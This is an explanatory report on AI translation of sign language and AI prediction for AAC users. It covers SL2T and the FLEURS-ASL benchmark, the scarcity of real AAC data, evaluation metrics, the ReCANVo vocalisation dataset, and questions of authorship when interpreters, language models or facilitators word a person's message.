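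A specialist system called MMSTL, trained on each of the two collections, did far better, scoring 75 per cent on the forecasts and 57 per cent on the everyday sentences. But it scored only 25 per cent on questions about numbers in the everyday sentences, and a translation with the wrong number is not much use for a dose or an appointment, even if the topic is right.

### How SL2T turns signing into text

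SL2T works from points on the body, called landmarks. Google DeepMind says a program on the phone, MediaPipe Holistic, tracks these landmarks, so the phone can discard the video immediately. The model on the server writes the text while the person is still signing.

The announcement does not describe SL2T's internal design, but Tanzer, listed first on its core team, published a smaller predecessor in 2024. The predecessor takes 85 landmarks from every other frame and feeds them into T5, a language model pretrained on English text. Each frame's landmarks take the place of a word in the input, and T5 outputs the translation. The system can process up to 34 seconds of signing at once, along with its translation of what came before, which gives it some context for signs that refer to an earlier person or place.

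Because SL2T does not use glosses, it avoids losing the grammar that they leave out. It can also learn from captioned signing that nobody has annotated, which is how it could use more than 100,000 hours of signing.

Glosses may still help when data is scarce. *Beyond BLEU* (Ranum, Fish and colleagues, 2026) compared six systems on PHOENIX14T. It used a language model's answers to questions to measure how much of the important content each translation kept. The one system trained with glosses scored 9.3 points higher than the others, whose scores were nearly identical. But PHOENIX14T has only 11 hours of signing, while SL2T had about nine thousand times as much.

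Landmarks lose information too. In a 2024 paper, Tanzer calls the approach "fundamentally flawed" because landmarks leave out meaningful features such as the tongue and cannot handle people with missing or unusually formed fingers. SL2T still uses landmarks from MediaPipe Holistic. Google DeepMind gives privacy as the reason for sending landmarks instead of video, so some signers may be getting worse translations in exchange for privacy.

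### What a score of 70 means

SL2T scored 70 BLEURT on the FLEURS-ASL benchmark without training on it. Tanzer created FLEURS-ASL by hiring five Certified Deaf Interpreters, who are deaf or hard of hearing professionals with native or near-native signing, to translate English sentences from Wikipedia into ASL. The interpreters spent five to six hours preparing for each hour of video, whereas television interpreters have to keep up with live speech. The benchmark contains 7.5 hours of video covering 1,749 sentences. To score a system, researchers have it translate the signing back into English and compare its output with the original sentences.

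| Translator | BLEURT on FLEURS-ASL |
|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro (2024) | 20.6 |
| GPT-4o (2024) | 32.2 |
| Tanzer's landmark model (2024) | 37.2 |
| A native Deaf signer | 64.6 |
| SL2T (2026) | 70 |

The scores come from different parts of the benchmark, so small differences mean little, but Google DeepMind says SL2T's score is well above any published before. *Lost in Translation, Found in Embeddings* (2025) had reported improving on the previous best of 38.3.

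SL2T's lead over the Deaf signer is much less convincing. The signer translated only 40 sentences, which Tanzer warns may not be representative. BLEURT also compares each translation with one particular English sentence, so a signer who understands the ASL perfectly may score lower for wording the English differently from Wikipedia. Tanzer thought the human translations looked good despite their modest score. A model trained on a lot of written English may be better at producing the kind of sentence that scores well.

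Tanzer notes that the sentences could be in a model's training text, because they come from Wikipedia and researchers use them widely. A model that has memorised a sentence could reconstruct it from a few recognised signs. Google DeepMind's announcement does not say whether the company checked for this.

The signer made real mistakes, such as reading "6,500" as "2,500" because the angle of the interpreter's hand hid a finger. A test with more Deaf translators, and with Deaf judges comparing the English with the signing, would better show whether SL2T understands ASL as well as people do.

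Even a perfect score would leave a lot untested. The interpreters recorded themselves in professional settings with clean backgrounds, mostly signing factual prose in the third person, with no dialogue and little about Deaf life. They also had to keep the sentences in their English order, which limits how natural the ASL can be. Pixel users may sign with one hand while holding the phone in the other. Google DeepMind says it improved SL2T for one-handed signing, but its announcement gives no score for it.

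### Errors that fluent English hides

Google DeepMind published five of SL2T's translations next to the original English. The translations are impressive. A sentence about income tax in federal countries comes through almost intact. In another, a rugby tournament that "kicked off" at 10 a.m. becomes "Games start at 10 a.m.", which loses the past tense.

In the worst of the five sentences, which has the fingerspelling error, a bird of prey "eats grey". SL2T also left out the bird's claws, which the signer had shown with a classifier (a handshape that depicts a type of object). Google DeepMind lists rare signs, rapid fingerspelling, passive constructions, classifiers and tense without context as remaining weaknesses. Five selected sentences can't show how often these errors occur.

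Fingerspelling errors could matter a lot, because signers often spell names and technical terms. Context helps a model guess "prey" in a sentence about birds, but it helps less with a surname or the name of a drug. Developers can use fingerspelling collections such as FSboard to work on these errors.

Plausible errors are more worrying than ones like "eats grey" because they are harder to notice. *Rethinking Sign Language Translation* (2026) examines systems trained on German weather forecasts. One system translated the greeting "Dear viewers, good evening" as a goodbye wishing viewers a nice evening. Another turned a forecast of heavy snow and stormy winds into one of pleasant spells, dense clouds and showers. The systems had learned what forecasts usually sound like and filled the gaps with stock phrases. *SignFLIP* (2026) gives a subtler example from Chinese Sign Language, where "When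 did you and Zhang meet?" became "When did you meet your Zhang?"

The usual scores can miss such errors. Ranum and colleagues conclude that a higher BLEU score alone is not evidence that a system understands signing better. Testa and colleagues found that MMSTL and another specialist system had similar BLEU scores on the German forecasts, but MMSTL preserved 75 per cent of the facts and the other system 69 per cent.

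Karabüklü and colleagues look for specific gaps. They took 1,275 ASL clips and paired the correct English translation of each with a version that differs in one respect, such as a film starting at 8 instead of 7. They then measured how surprising a model finds each sentence, given the video:

surprisal = −(1/n) × Σ log p(next token | earlier tokens, video)

Here n is the number of tokens in the sentence, and p is the probability the model gives each one. The model passes if the wrong sentence has the higher surprisal, so guessing would pass 50 per cent of the time. This tests whether the model has picked up the relevant detail from the signing, even if its own translation would use different words.

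Karabüklü and colleagues tested SHuBERT+ByT5, a leading open system for translating ASL. It did better than chance on eight of nine types of sentence, including numbers, fingerspelling and negation. The exception was yes-or-no questions, where it favoured "Jen and Joe are married" over "Are Jen and Joe married?" ASL marks this difference only with the eyebrows. Hiding the hands clearly hurt the model's performance, but hiding the face or body did not always do so, so the model apparently did not use some of the grammar.

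SL2T may be better at this, since it had far more training data and its landmarks include the face, but Google DeepMind's announcement gives no separate results for questions, negation or conditionals. If SL2T has the same weakness, Gemini could receive a signed yes-or-no question as a statement.

Evidence on SL2T from outside Google seems to be mostly demonstrations. *Pixel 11's sign language translation feature looks seriously useful in real-world demo* (Keverenge, 2026) describes a Reddit video in which the feature keeps up with a person signing to the phone. The video shows that the feature can work outside a launch event, but not how often it fails or for whom. Google DeepMind ran studies with Deaf users and reports that its testers found signing faster and more natural than typing in English, but its announcement does not include error rates from those studies.

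The tool also comes with a warning, which Glenn (2026) quotes in the headline *Google Releases AI Sign Language Tool ‘Strictly for Low-Stakes Communication’*. The warning seems right because the tool's errors can look like ordinary English. Signers can check the English before sending it, but checking is hardest for the people who most need the translation. An independent test would need Deaf signers of different ages, regions and dialects to use the phone for ordinary tasks, and bilingual Deaf judges to compare the translations with what each person signed.

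### Producing signing

Producing signing is a separate problem from understanding it, and is harder to score. A system that translates signing into English can leave out a detail and still write a good sentence, but a system that signs must produce the right handshapes, movements and facial expressions at the same time, or the result may be impossible to follow.

*SignGPT* (2026), which is not the British project of the same name, describes a system that tries to hold a very short conversation in ASL. The system translates a signed question into English, uses a small Llama model to write a reply, and turns the reply into a sequence of body poses. Researchers often score generated signing by machine-translating it back into English and comparing the result with the intended sentence. In *SignGPT*, the system that translates the signing back is related to the one that produced it, so it may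 be able to translate movements that a Deaf person could not understand.

Asking people is a better way to evaluate generated signing. In *SignFLIP*, participants watch the generated signing without seeing the intended sentence, write down what they think it means, and rate how easy it was to understand. They also rate whether the finger movements are clear and whether the skeleton's posture is physically possible. Such basic questions suggest that generated signing is still at an early stage. These ratings cannot be compared directly with BLEURT scores for translation into English.

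Google DeepMind says it is working on generating signing, but SL2T only translates signing into text. Someone can now ask Gemini a question in ASL but still has to read the answer in English.

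## What data exist from AAC users and nonspeaking people, and how well do models serve them?

Signing is scarce in training data, but researchers can collect thousands of hours of it from the web, while they have no comparable public collection of real messages from AAC users. Instead, they use sentences that come mostly from people who speak. Many of the measured benefits of AI for AAC come from simulations. The main public dataset for people who communicate mainly by sounds contains recordings of eight people.

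### Why real messages are scarce

AAC users produce fewer words to collect because most AAC is slow. *It's Complicated* (Frisch, Wade and colleagues, 2026), a paper on how to evaluate AI in AAC, reports that people speak at over 150 words a minute, while text-based AAC can be as slow as 2. *Adapting Large Language Models for Character-based Augmentative and Alternative Communication* (Gaines and Vertanen, 2025) puts the average for nonspeaking users closer to 5. At 5 words a minute, someone who composed messages for four hours a day would produce 1,200 words, which a speaker could say in about eight minutes.

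Most of these words are also private conversation. Some devices log them, but the logs stay with the user or the manufacturer. When someone first opens data logging on a PRC-Saltillo device, a notice warns that logging "collects personal communication" and offers a password. The user can save the log to a file or upload it to a website for analysis. CoughDrop, a communication app, exchanges logs with remote servers over an encrypted connection.

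According to AssistiveWare's *Privacy matters*, the company, which makes the Proloquo apps, gives parents and therapists no access to usage data. The message histories in two of its apps have no timestamps and can't be exported. This protects users, but those who want to donate their messages have no easy way to do so. None of these companies seems to have published a large set of real messages.

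For *Bridging the Social & Technical Divide in Augmentative and Alternative Communication*, Martin and Nagalakshmi (2024) interviewed 12 autistic adults who use AAC at least occasionally. None was comfortable with an app that always logged their exact words. Four would sometimes allow logging if they controlled what the app recorded and when. Three worried about logs reaching people with power over them.

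Logging can also change what people say. *I, Robot?* (Weinberg, Gonzalez Penuela and colleagues, 2025) describes how its lead author, who has used AAC full-time for over a decade, recorded his side of every face-to-face conversation for seven months. Within two weeks he noticed he was avoiding swear words, gossip and dark jokes. When he wanted to complain to a friend about a neighbour, he went back to his old notes app so there would be no record.

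He still collected 19,764 messages, averaging 8.5 words each, or about 168,000 words. Before training a model on them, he and his colleagues removed messages he did not want to disclose, and a filter for offensive language removed another 269. So even with a very willing user, the training data left out part of how he talks.

Other collections of real AAC use are tiny. For the *ASDBank AAC Minimally Speaking Autism Corpus*, MacDonald-Prégent and Nadig (2024) recorded autistic children with little speech while their parents learned to introduce AAC. Eighteen families agreed to take part, and 14 let the team share their videos. Each child was due to appear in five five-minute samples, two of them from before AAC was introduced. The corpus therefore offers at most four and a half hours of interaction with AAC, and only faculty, postdocs and speech-language pathologists can access it directly.

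*SpeakFaster Observer* (Tomanek, Cave and colleagues, 2023) describes a tool for recording eye-gaze typing over long periods. The researchers tested it with one person who has amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), the most common form of motor neurone disease.

### Messages that speaking people imagined

Word prediction works best when the training text resembles what the user wants to say, and telephone transcripts and news reports do not closely resemble AAC messages. For *The Imagination of Crowds* (2011), Vertanen and Kristensson therefore paid online workers to invent messages that an AAC user might send.

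The invented messages were too few to train a good model on their own, so Vertanen and Kristensson used them to find similar sentences in much larger collections of tweets, blogs and forum posts. The selection method compares two models:

score(s) = H_AAC(s) − H_general(s)

Here H is the surprisal of sentence s, the measure Karabüklü and colleagues used to test ASL translation, but computed without video input. The first model was trained on the invented messages and the second on general text. A sentence scores low if it fits the AAC-like messages better than it fits general text. For example, "Can you move my pillow?" would probably score low and "Shares fell sharply on Tuesday" high.

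The usual way to evaluate such a predictor is perplexity:

perplexity = exp(surprisal)

Vertanen and Kristensson's best model had 60 to 82 per cent lower perplexity on three sets of AAC-like messages than a model trained only on telephone transcripts. Perplexity measures how hard it is to predict the next word, and a perplexity of 2 is equivalent, on average, to choosing between two equally likely words. Vertanen and Kristensson estimated that the reduction could save users 5 to 11 per cent of their keystrokes.

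This was a sensible solution to a shortage, and other researchers adopted it. *A Collection of Conversational AAC-like Communications* (Vertanen, 2013) provides 1,506 invented messages as a shared test set. According to *Restricting vocabulary size in pediatric augmentative and alternative communication*, researchers in the field usually train models on the parts of ordinary text that look most like AAC, then test them on a small AAC set.

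If crowdworkers' guesses about AAC users shape both the training and the test, a model can repeat their mistakes and still score well. For example, they might underestimate how often AAC users talk about pain, equipment or being misunderstood.

The workers' instructions may create other differences. Gaines and Vertanen needed new test messages because the public ones could already be in language models' training data. For conversational messages, they paid each worker 80 cents to write eight sentences on one of five situations: opening a conversation, closing one, the weather, meals or travel. They asked for good spelling and no abbreviations, then corrected the remaining errors. Someone who needs several seconds for each letter has a strong reason to abbreviate and leave mistakes uncorrected, and a test made of clean sentences cannot measure how well a model handles messages like "wtr pls".

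### Predicting the next letter

Some AAC systems need predictions one letter at a time. In Dasher, the user steers through boxes of letters, and likely letters get bigger boxes. In Nomon, each letter has a small clock beside it, and the user presses a single switch when the hand on the right letter's clock reaches noon. Selecting one letter can take several presses, and better predictions reduce that number.

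Large language models are awkward to use for predicting the next letter because they predict tokens, not single letters. If someone has typed "yeste", a model may split it into "y" and "este", a combination that rarely appeared in its training data because "yesterday" is normally split differently. When Gaines and Vertanen used only the first letter of the predicted next token, the model gave "r" a probability of 0.0047.

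To solve this, they remove the unfinished word and let the model write it again. The program keeps only the versions that begin with "yeste", adds up their probabilities for each possible next letter, and scales the totals to sum to one. The probability of "r" rises to 0.9999.

They also tried to make the models better suited to AAC. Because they had no large set of real AAC messages, they trained a classifier on three substitutes: news for text unlike AAC, forum posts from mobile devices for written AAC, and everyday dialogues and text messages for spoken AAC. The classifier labelled 85.7 per cent of unseen sentences correctly. They ran it over 87.5 billion words of web text and kept the 4 billion words that looked most like AAC, along with 130 million words of film subtitles.

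The scores therefore measure resemblance to forum posts and chats. No AAC user judged which sentences would be useful. The best method used OPT-350m, a small language model that might fit on a user's own device, and it did slightly better when trained on the dialogues and text messages alone, without the sorted text. The sorted text did help a different model that predicts characters directly and runs almost seven times faster.

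Gaines and Vertanen estimated the practical benefit by simulating an on-screen keyboard that offers five words at a time:

keystroke savings = (keystrokes without predictions − keystrokes with predictions) / keystrokes without predictions

Typing "yesterday" and a space takes ten keystrokes. If the word appears in the list after "ye", the user needs three, two for the letters and one for the selection. The saving is (10 − 3) / 10, or 70 per cent. The table compares OPT-350m, before and after the extra training, with an older kind of model that counts sequences of characters in AAC-like text.

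| Test text | Older model | OPT-350m | OPT-350m after extra training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crowdworkers' written messages | 59.7% | 61.7% | 65.2% |
| Crowdworkers' conversational messages | 60.0% | 65.1% | 67.2% |
| Vertanen's 2013 test set | 61.0% | 64.2% | 66.3% |
| Messages that people with ALS stored for later use | 62.2% | 61.9% | 64.7% |
| Presentations by one AAC user | 55.3% | 63.1% | 62.7% |

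Gaines and Vertanen give the example of someone who types by looking at each key for one second. An average conversational sentence would take 40 seconds without predictions, 16.0 with the older model and 13.1 with the best one. Most of the benefit therefore comes from having predictions at all, and switching from the older model to the best one cuts the time by another 18 per cent. These are best-case figures, because the simulated user makes no typing errors, always notices the right word and spends no time reading the list of predictions.

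The last row is the most interesting because its text comes from someone who writes with AAC. The extra training improved results on every other text but made them slightly worse on this one. This person has ALS, uses Dasher and wrote about life experiences in sentences averaging 94 characters, while the crowdworkers' sentences averaged 31 to 40. The result shows that "AAC-like" text can fail to match what an AAC user writes. It does not show that the adapted model would be worse for this person's everyday chat, because prepared talks differ from conversation.

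Predicting whole phrases can save more movements. *Using Large Language Models to Accelerate Communication* (Cai, Venugopalan and colleagues, 2023) presents SpeakFaster, which uses a language model to expand heavily abbreviated messages. In an earlier version, the user typed only the first letter of each word. A simulation suggested that SpeakFaster would save 57 per cent more movements than an ordinary predictive keyboard. In a pilot, 19 people who did not use AAC typed with it by hand and saved about as many movements as the simulation predicted, but their overall typing speed changed little. Making fewer movements could still be a large benefit for someone who finds each one exhausting.

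### Suggestions in real conversations

After recording his messages, Weinberg had OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini trained on them for about $120. For three months he used an app in which the model suggested how to finish what he was typing. He accepted suggestions in only 153 of 6,564 messages, or 2.3 per cent. When he accepted one, he took an average of 7.5 words and at most 55.

His typing speed averaged 41.7 words a minute with suggestions and 31.4 without, a gain that Weinberg and colleagues call marginal. The speeds varied greatly from message to message, and he may have accepted suggestions mainly in sentences that were easy to predict.

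The model's usefulness also varied greatly by situation, which the averages don't show. During a visit to a technology company's research lab, the model helped him explain his work, and he accepted nine suggestions in full. It could mix Spanish and English as he does, and in one message about his research he typed only 8 of the 25 words. But when he helped a friend debug code, the suggestions were irrelevant or wrong in 66 of 68 messages. At an airport, late for a flight, he rejected all 130 suggestions. The model received only the message he was typing, not the conversation around it, which probably explains many of these failures.

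Training the model on his own words created a different problem. Its output sometimes mentioned his religious background, which a generic model would have had no information about, when he was introducing himself to a colleague or chatting about the weekend.

One fast typist who designed his own app cannot represent AAC users in general. Someone who selects letters with a switch at 2 words a minute would save much more time by accepting a predicted phrase, but would also lose more if the phrase was bad, because each correction takes several actions. Frisch and colleagues note that correcting errors can take up most of a user's time, and suggest that tired users may increasingly accept long predictions.

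In *"The less I type, the better"* (2023), Valencia, Cave and colleagues had a language model expand single words into complete sentences, using the conversation and background information about the user. This saves a lot of typing, but the model has to infer much of the meaning. Given "water", it must infer whether the user wants a drink, has spilled one or is worried about a leak. Weinberg and colleagues cite research by Valencia's group in which AAC users were wary of seeming lazy or inauthentic if they relied on AI-generated replies.

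The AAC users Martin and Nagalakshmi interviewed were divided about this kind of help. Eleven of the 12 raised the problem of speed, and four liked having words suggested. But some complained that apps learned their misspellings or suggested words that did not suit the occasion, and one had turned off all predictions. Ten stored whole phrases in advance, which is also fast but leaves the wording to the user.

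Half of the participants said automatic personalisation was never acceptable, more than rejected any other feature on the list. But Gaines and Vertanen expect much bigger improvements from adapting models to each user's own text. Some participants did not object to a feature if they chose to turn it on and could easily turn it off, so the two positions may be compatible, for example if an app learns only from messages the user picks.

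We can learn little from these interviews about some other groups. All the participants were white, lived in the United States and spoke English natively, and only two used AAC full-time. Martin and Nagalakshmi recruited them online, and all wanted to type at least some of the time. People who cannot read, or who type only with their eyes because of ALS, may want quite different things.

Researchers also have no agreed way to measure whether AI improves AAC. Frisch and colleagues point out that words per minute means little if the words are wrong. Counting wrong words is not enough either, since a rewording that is harmless in small talk may be serious in a doctor's office. In many laboratory tests, people copy set phrases, which makes errors easy to count but leaves out the work of deciding what to say. Frisch and colleagues suggest letting people write freely, asking them later whether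 each message expressed what they meant, and checking whether it achieved its purpose. Tests should also include names, passwords and other text that a model is unlikely to predict.

No one seems to have measured how well chatbots such as ChatGPT and Gemini understand AAC users' own messages. Language models generally handle typos and missing words well, so they may do well with short, abbreviated requests. But there is no standard test made of real AAC messages to show how often they misread them.

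### Symbols that somebody else chose

There is even less data from symbol users than from people who type. A log of a symbol user's messages also reflects the choices of whoever set up their board.

AssistiveWare's *Measuring AAC user linguistic competence* examines this problem using data from four weeks in late 2024 and made-up case studies. Pressing a button labelled "finished" or "all done" records a grammatical form in the log long before the user could have built it themselves. The size of the grid also affects what people produce. Someone who says "want juice" every day may have no button for "I'm fed up with juice". A model trained on such logs would learn patterns that come from the board as well as from the person.

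Prediction could still help people find symbols faster. *Predictive Authoring for Brazilian Portuguese Augmentative and Alternative Communication (2023)* addresses prediction for messages built from pictures. Frisch and colleagues have not shown that large language models improve symbol prediction, but they think the models probably can, because such models adapt to new languages with little data.

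Image generators could also help, by letting a parent or therapist create a missing symbol in seconds instead of searching a library for it. *AI and Global AAC Symbol Communication* describes how existing symbol sets can lack culturally suitable vocabulary and fail to match everyday phrases in languages whose spoken and formal varieties differ. Generated pictures could fill these gaps or repeat them. If a generator's training images mostly show Western weddings, it may draw a white dress for "wedding" in a country where brides wear red. An adult would notice the strange picture and ask for another, but a child may not recognise the word.

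Similar bias could affect the choice of words. *Helping or Homogenizing? (2025)* studies trainee speech-language pathologists who use generative AI to help program AAC as the need arises. As the title suggests, one concern is that different users will end up with much the same vocabulary. A therapist who accepts the first ten words suggested for "playground" may get "swing" and "slide" but not the name of the child's best friend.

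The reasons to expect this bias are much clearer than its size. No large test seems to have measured how often generated symbols show the wrong food, clothes, homes or skin tones for the people who will use them. Such a test would be fairly simple. Researchers could generate symbols for the same few hundred words for several countries, then ask symbol users there to match each picture to its meaning.

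### Sounds without words

*ReCANVo* (Johnson, Narain and colleagues, 2023) contains 7,077 sounds from eight people aged 6 to 23 who had fewer than ten spoken words. The participants had autism, cerebral palsy, genetic conditions or a combination of these, and made limited use of AAC and signing. Their sounds included grunts, yells, laughter and attempts at words.

Participants usually wore a small recorder at home and during ordinary activities. When a participant made a sound, a relative who knew them well tapped a label on a phone. Six labels were the same for everyone: frustration, delight, dysregulation (general distress or discomfort), self-talk, request and social. Families could add up to four more from a list, such as "help", "hunger" or "tablet".

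The researchers then matched the labels to the recordings. Software detected loud segments, and timing rules assigned each one to a nearby tap. A sound could start up to 15 seconds before the tap, because a parent helping a child cannot always reach the phone at once. A researcher listened to every clip and discarded those without a vocalisation.

The relatives could see what a recording leaves out. For example, if someone makes a sound and points at a cup, a parent can recognise a request for a drink. People with few words may also communicate differently, or not at all, in a laboratory. Labels from a close relative at home are therefore probably the best available evidence of what the sounds mean.

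The labels are still interpretations, as Johnson and colleagues acknowledge. The researchers checked them against the surrounding audio, where a parent might say "I know you want to go outside". That can catch a wrong tap or a timing error, but if the parent has misunderstood, the label and the comment will both be wrong in the same way. Having two relatives label the same sounds separately would be a stronger check, but the researchers report no such comparison.

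The instructions also made the data less ambiguous than everyday sounds. Relatives labelled a sound only when they felt confident about it, and chose one label even if the sound expressed, for example, both frustration and a request. A model may therefore do well on these recordings but badly on the ambiguous sounds for which a carer most needs help. Each label covers two or three clips on average, so if a developer splits the clips at random, near-identical sounds from the same moment can end up in both the training and test data, making the score too high.

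A model trained on ReCANVo can learn which sounds a mother associates with her son's requests, which might help a new carer who has not yet learned them. *Quantifying Speech Production Coordination from Non- and Minimally-Speaking Individuals*, a later study of the same eight people, proposes this kind of use for people who do not know the speaker. But data from eight people cannot show that a model would work for anyone else, especially in a group this varied. The labels also do not show whether a sound was deliberate, because Johnson and colleagues count any sound that informs a listener as communication.

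They estimate that one to two million people in the United States have similarly few or no spoken words. They hope better communication technology will eventually let people say for themselves what their sounds mean. Until then, a model's accuracy is limited by how well relatives interpret those sounds.

### Talking to a voice interface

Many AAC users speak some of the time. Speech recognisers generally make more errors when a condition such as cerebral palsy or ALS affects the voice, because they learn mostly from typical speech. Training on recordings of similar voices, or of the same person, can reduce these errors. A low average error rate on ordinary recordings is therefore weak evidence that a voice assistant will understand a particular person, and it doesn't measure how well the assistant interprets sounds like those in ReCANVo, which contain no words.

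A speech-generating device avoids some of these problems because it pronounces a word the same way every time. But even people can find its voice hard to follow. Seven of Martin and Nagalakshmi's participants found the available voices hard to understand or hear, and three could not use their AAC to talk on the phone. Eight showed people text on a screen, with or without speech, but a voice-only assistant cannot read a screen.

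Many voice interfaces also treat a short silence as the end of a person's turn. Someone who produces 2 words a minute leaves about 30 seconds between words, so an interface that waits even five seconds will cut them off after the first word. Users can avoid these gaps by composing the whole message before playing it, but the assistant then has to wait silently while they write each reply, perhaps for several minutes.

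Developers could let users set a longer wait or press a button to mark the end of their turn. Typing directly to a chatbot avoids the problem, but doesn't help in a car, on a phone line or with a device that only accepts speech. No published figure seems to exist for how often the voice modes of current AI models interrupt AAC users. A test would have to include slow speakers and several speech-generating devices, and count how many messages each assistant received in full.

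## Whose words are they when an interpreter, a helper or a language model phrases the message?

Even when a message reaches an AI model in full, its author may not have chosen the words. Interpreters translate signing into English, language models expand an AAC user's few words into a sentence, and helpers hold a letterboard or steady a hand while a nonspeaking person spells. A developer who keeps only the finished text cannot tell whether the author worded it alone.

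An interpreter normally conveys the signer's meaning but chooses the words, while a language model may infer the wrong meaning. In facilitated communication, where a helper supports the typist's hand or arm, controlled tests have found that helpers write the messages without realising it.

### Interpreters

Suppose a developer pays a Deaf woman to compare two chatbot answers about complaining to a landlord. She signs that the first one grovels. To show how, she plays the tenant, lowers her head and signs the complaint with tiny, timid movements. The interpreter says, "The first one is too apologetic."

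That is a fair translation, but it leaves out which phrases she was mimicking and how strongly she disliked them. The interpreter also chose "apologetic" over "grovelling" or "weak", so anyone who studies her vocabulary is partly studying the interpreter's. A different interpreter might make her sound more formal or less educated.

Interpreting can distort a signer's rating even if she just picks an answer without explaining why. If she asks to see both answers in ASL, the interpreter may smooth out a clumsy sentence or explain an English idiom. She then rates the ASL versions, but the reward model receives her vote with the English text, which she may never have read, so it could learn that she likes the clumsy sentence.

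Signing translated from English also differs from what a signer would say herself. Live interpreters leave things out and use stock phrases, and they have to start signing before the speaker has finished. A signer telling her own story decides what is worth telling, and she can set out the people and furniture in the space around her before she makes them move.

The Deaf interpreters who recorded the FLEURS-ASL benchmark had hours to prepare, but they still had to keep the sentences in the same order as the English text. Hiring Deaf interpreters can improve the signing in a dataset, but translated Wikipedia articles are still a poor guide to what Deaf people say to each other.

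Hearing interpreters are also tempting substitutes for Deaf raters, because they sign and are easy for an English-speaking team to work with. They can judge whether an avatar has signed "chest pain" correctly, but Deaf patients should be the ones to say whether they would trust that avatar in an emergency department. Interpreters may also have a professional interest in the answer.

One big advantage of interpreted messages over other mediated messages is that, if the developer keeps the video, a second bilingual person can compare the English with what the signer said.

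### Language models

Imagine that an AAC user selects "sister" and "hospital". A language model could reasonably offer any of these:

- My sister is in hospital.
- My sister works at the hospital.
- I want my sister to come to the hospital with me.

A nurse who hears the first sentence may offer sympathy when the user wanted her to phone someone. A user who can read all three sentences can pick the right one. If the app speaks the first one automatically, or the user can't read, the model determines what the user says.

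The model's guesses can then return to it as training data. Say 100 people enter these two words, and a fifth of those who meant the second or third sentence settle for the first, because it is at the top and correcting it is hard work. The share of messages logged as the first sentence is then:

logged share = m + s × (1 − m)

Here m is the share of people who meant that sentence, and s is the share of the others who settle for it. If m is 0.5 and s is 0.2, the logged share is 0.6. A developer trains the next version on this log, and the new version drops the least common sentence from its menu. Half of the people who meant the dropped sentence now type it out, and the other half settle for the first one.

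| Sentence | What people meant | First log | Second log |
|---|---|---|---|
| My sister is in hospital | 50 | 60 | 66 |
| My sister works at the hospital | 30 | 24 | 24 |
| I want my sister to come with me | 20 | 16 | 10 |

These numbers are invented, and the drift would not necessarily continue. If the same share of people settle each time, the error stays at ten percentage points no matter how often the developer retrains the model. It grows only when a worse menu makes more people settle.

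The wording loses variety faster than the meaning does. In the second log, all 66 entries for the first sentence are identical because the model wrote them. People typing for themselves might have written "sis in hosp" or "Jen's back in hospital again". A developer who treats the log as a sample of how AAC users write would be training the model on its own style. The log could also be mistaken for preference data, since each user chose one sentence over two others, but some only chose the least bad option.

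The effect may be small for fast typists such as Weinberg, who rarely accepted his model's suggestions. Slower typists have more reason to accept them.

*AI, Communication Aids and the Challenge of Authentic Authorship* (Griffiths, Broomfield and colleagues, 2025) compares some uses of language models in AAC to facilitated communication. It uses casuistry, which means judging a new case by comparing it with an older, settled one. To show the similarity, the researchers had ChatGPT reply to a conversation partner with no input from a user. It chatted pleasantly about the rain and a pub crawl, and a listener could have taken this for a good conversation. They also gave ChatGPT a short profile of a Marvel fan from Mansfield and had it produce small talk whenever someone typed "next". If a carer writes the profile, the device may express the carer's idea of the user. Griffiths and colleagues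 describe the danger as "communication with someone else's content".

The comparison seems right for these two examples but much weaker for a literate user who reads a suggestion and can reject it. Griffiths and colleagues acknowledge this by distinguishing a user who understands and chooses a message from one who does not understand what the device is saying. They worry particularly about children who are still learning language. A child may need time to work out what she thinks as well as to say it. In one of their examples, a therapist asks a child who is in a photograph and how the child felt, and the child answers "nervous", "me" and "Mom". A model could turn those three words into a polished story, but the child would miss the practice of telling it.

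### What AAC users say about authorship

For *I did not know people talk without thinking about it*, Beneteau, Curtis and colleagues interviewed nine literate adults who use speech-generating AAC in meetings. None was using AI to generate speech, so their comments about it are expectations. Jade said she did not want AI because "I want to use my own words." Renee's app already used autocorrect, which sometimes inserted words that made no sense.

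John feared that AI would put words in AAC users' mouths, or "strengthen the biased notion that we are not the one expressing our thoughts". After his major speeches, people had asked him how the "so called machine" knew what to say. He has to defend his authorship even though he writes every word himself, and AI could make defending it harder.

The participants, who wanted control over their wording, often wrote messages before a meeting and rehearsed how the device pronounced them. J had a button with a prepared phrase for leading a group to a decision. These messages are quick to deliver and still entirely the user's own, but a log that records only when the device spoke would not show how much work went into them.

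Staff at Kadeem's bank hung up on him because they thought he was an AI, the opposite problem from a device inventing a user's reply. A developer who filters synthetic voices out of a training corpus to exclude AI-generated speech could make a similar mistake and also remove people who speak through a device.

Beneteau and colleagues themselves used a language model to summarize the interviews. They sent the summaries to the nine participants to check, and seven replied, confirming the summaries and adding information where needed. This is a sensible safeguard, but approving a summary takes less effort than writing one, and a participant may leave a slightly wrong phrase uncorrected.

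Concern about authorship extends beyond these nine people. *Use of artificial intelligence (AI) in augmentative and alternative communication (AAC)* (Griffiths, Slaughter and Waller, 2024) describes a UK conference workshop where members of the AAC community saw many possible benefits from AI but wanted to be sure that users really authored its output. They broadly supported a code of practice but had questions about what it should contain.

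### Facilitated communication

In facilitated communication (FC), a helper called a facilitator supports a disabled person's hand, wrist, arm or shoulder while they point to letters. Its supporters believed it revealed literacy nobody had suspected. To find out who was writing, researchers used message-passing tests, in which they showed the disabled person something the facilitator could not see and asked the person to name it.

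Wheeler, Jacobson and colleagues (1993) tested 12 people at an institutional autism programme, chosen because they were its most competent users of facilitated communication, with nine facilitators. In trials where the participant and the facilitator saw different pictures, the only correct labels typed were for the facilitator's picture. Without a facilitator, the participants could not do the task at all.

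*Do Critics of FC "Presume Lack of Competence"?*, a post on a website that campaigns against FC, adds that the facilitators believed firmly in the method and that the researchers expected to find some evidence that it worked. The researchers used pictures of everyday objects, let participants get used to the room and offered breaks. In 180 trials, no participant clearly named a picture that the facilitator could not see.

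The trials in which the typist and the facilitator saw different pictures are much stronger evidence than an ordinary failed test. Anxiety or trouble finding words could explain why someone types nothing or types the wrong word, but it can't easily explain why someone looking at a cup types the name of the object in the facilitator's picture.

Practice did not help either. Eberlin, McConnachie and colleagues (1993) gave 21 autistic people 20 hours of FC training. Some facilitators reported new abilities during the training, but none appeared in tests where the facilitators could not see or hear the questions. *Facilitated communication and authorship*, a 2014 systematic review, found "unequivocal evidence for facilitator control".

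*Facilitated Communication* (2018), a policy statement by the American Speech-Language-Hearing Association, advises against any use of facilitated communication (FC) and against treating messages produced with it as the disabled person's own. The statement also warns that FC has led to false allegations of sexual abuse. It does not apply to people who type independently.

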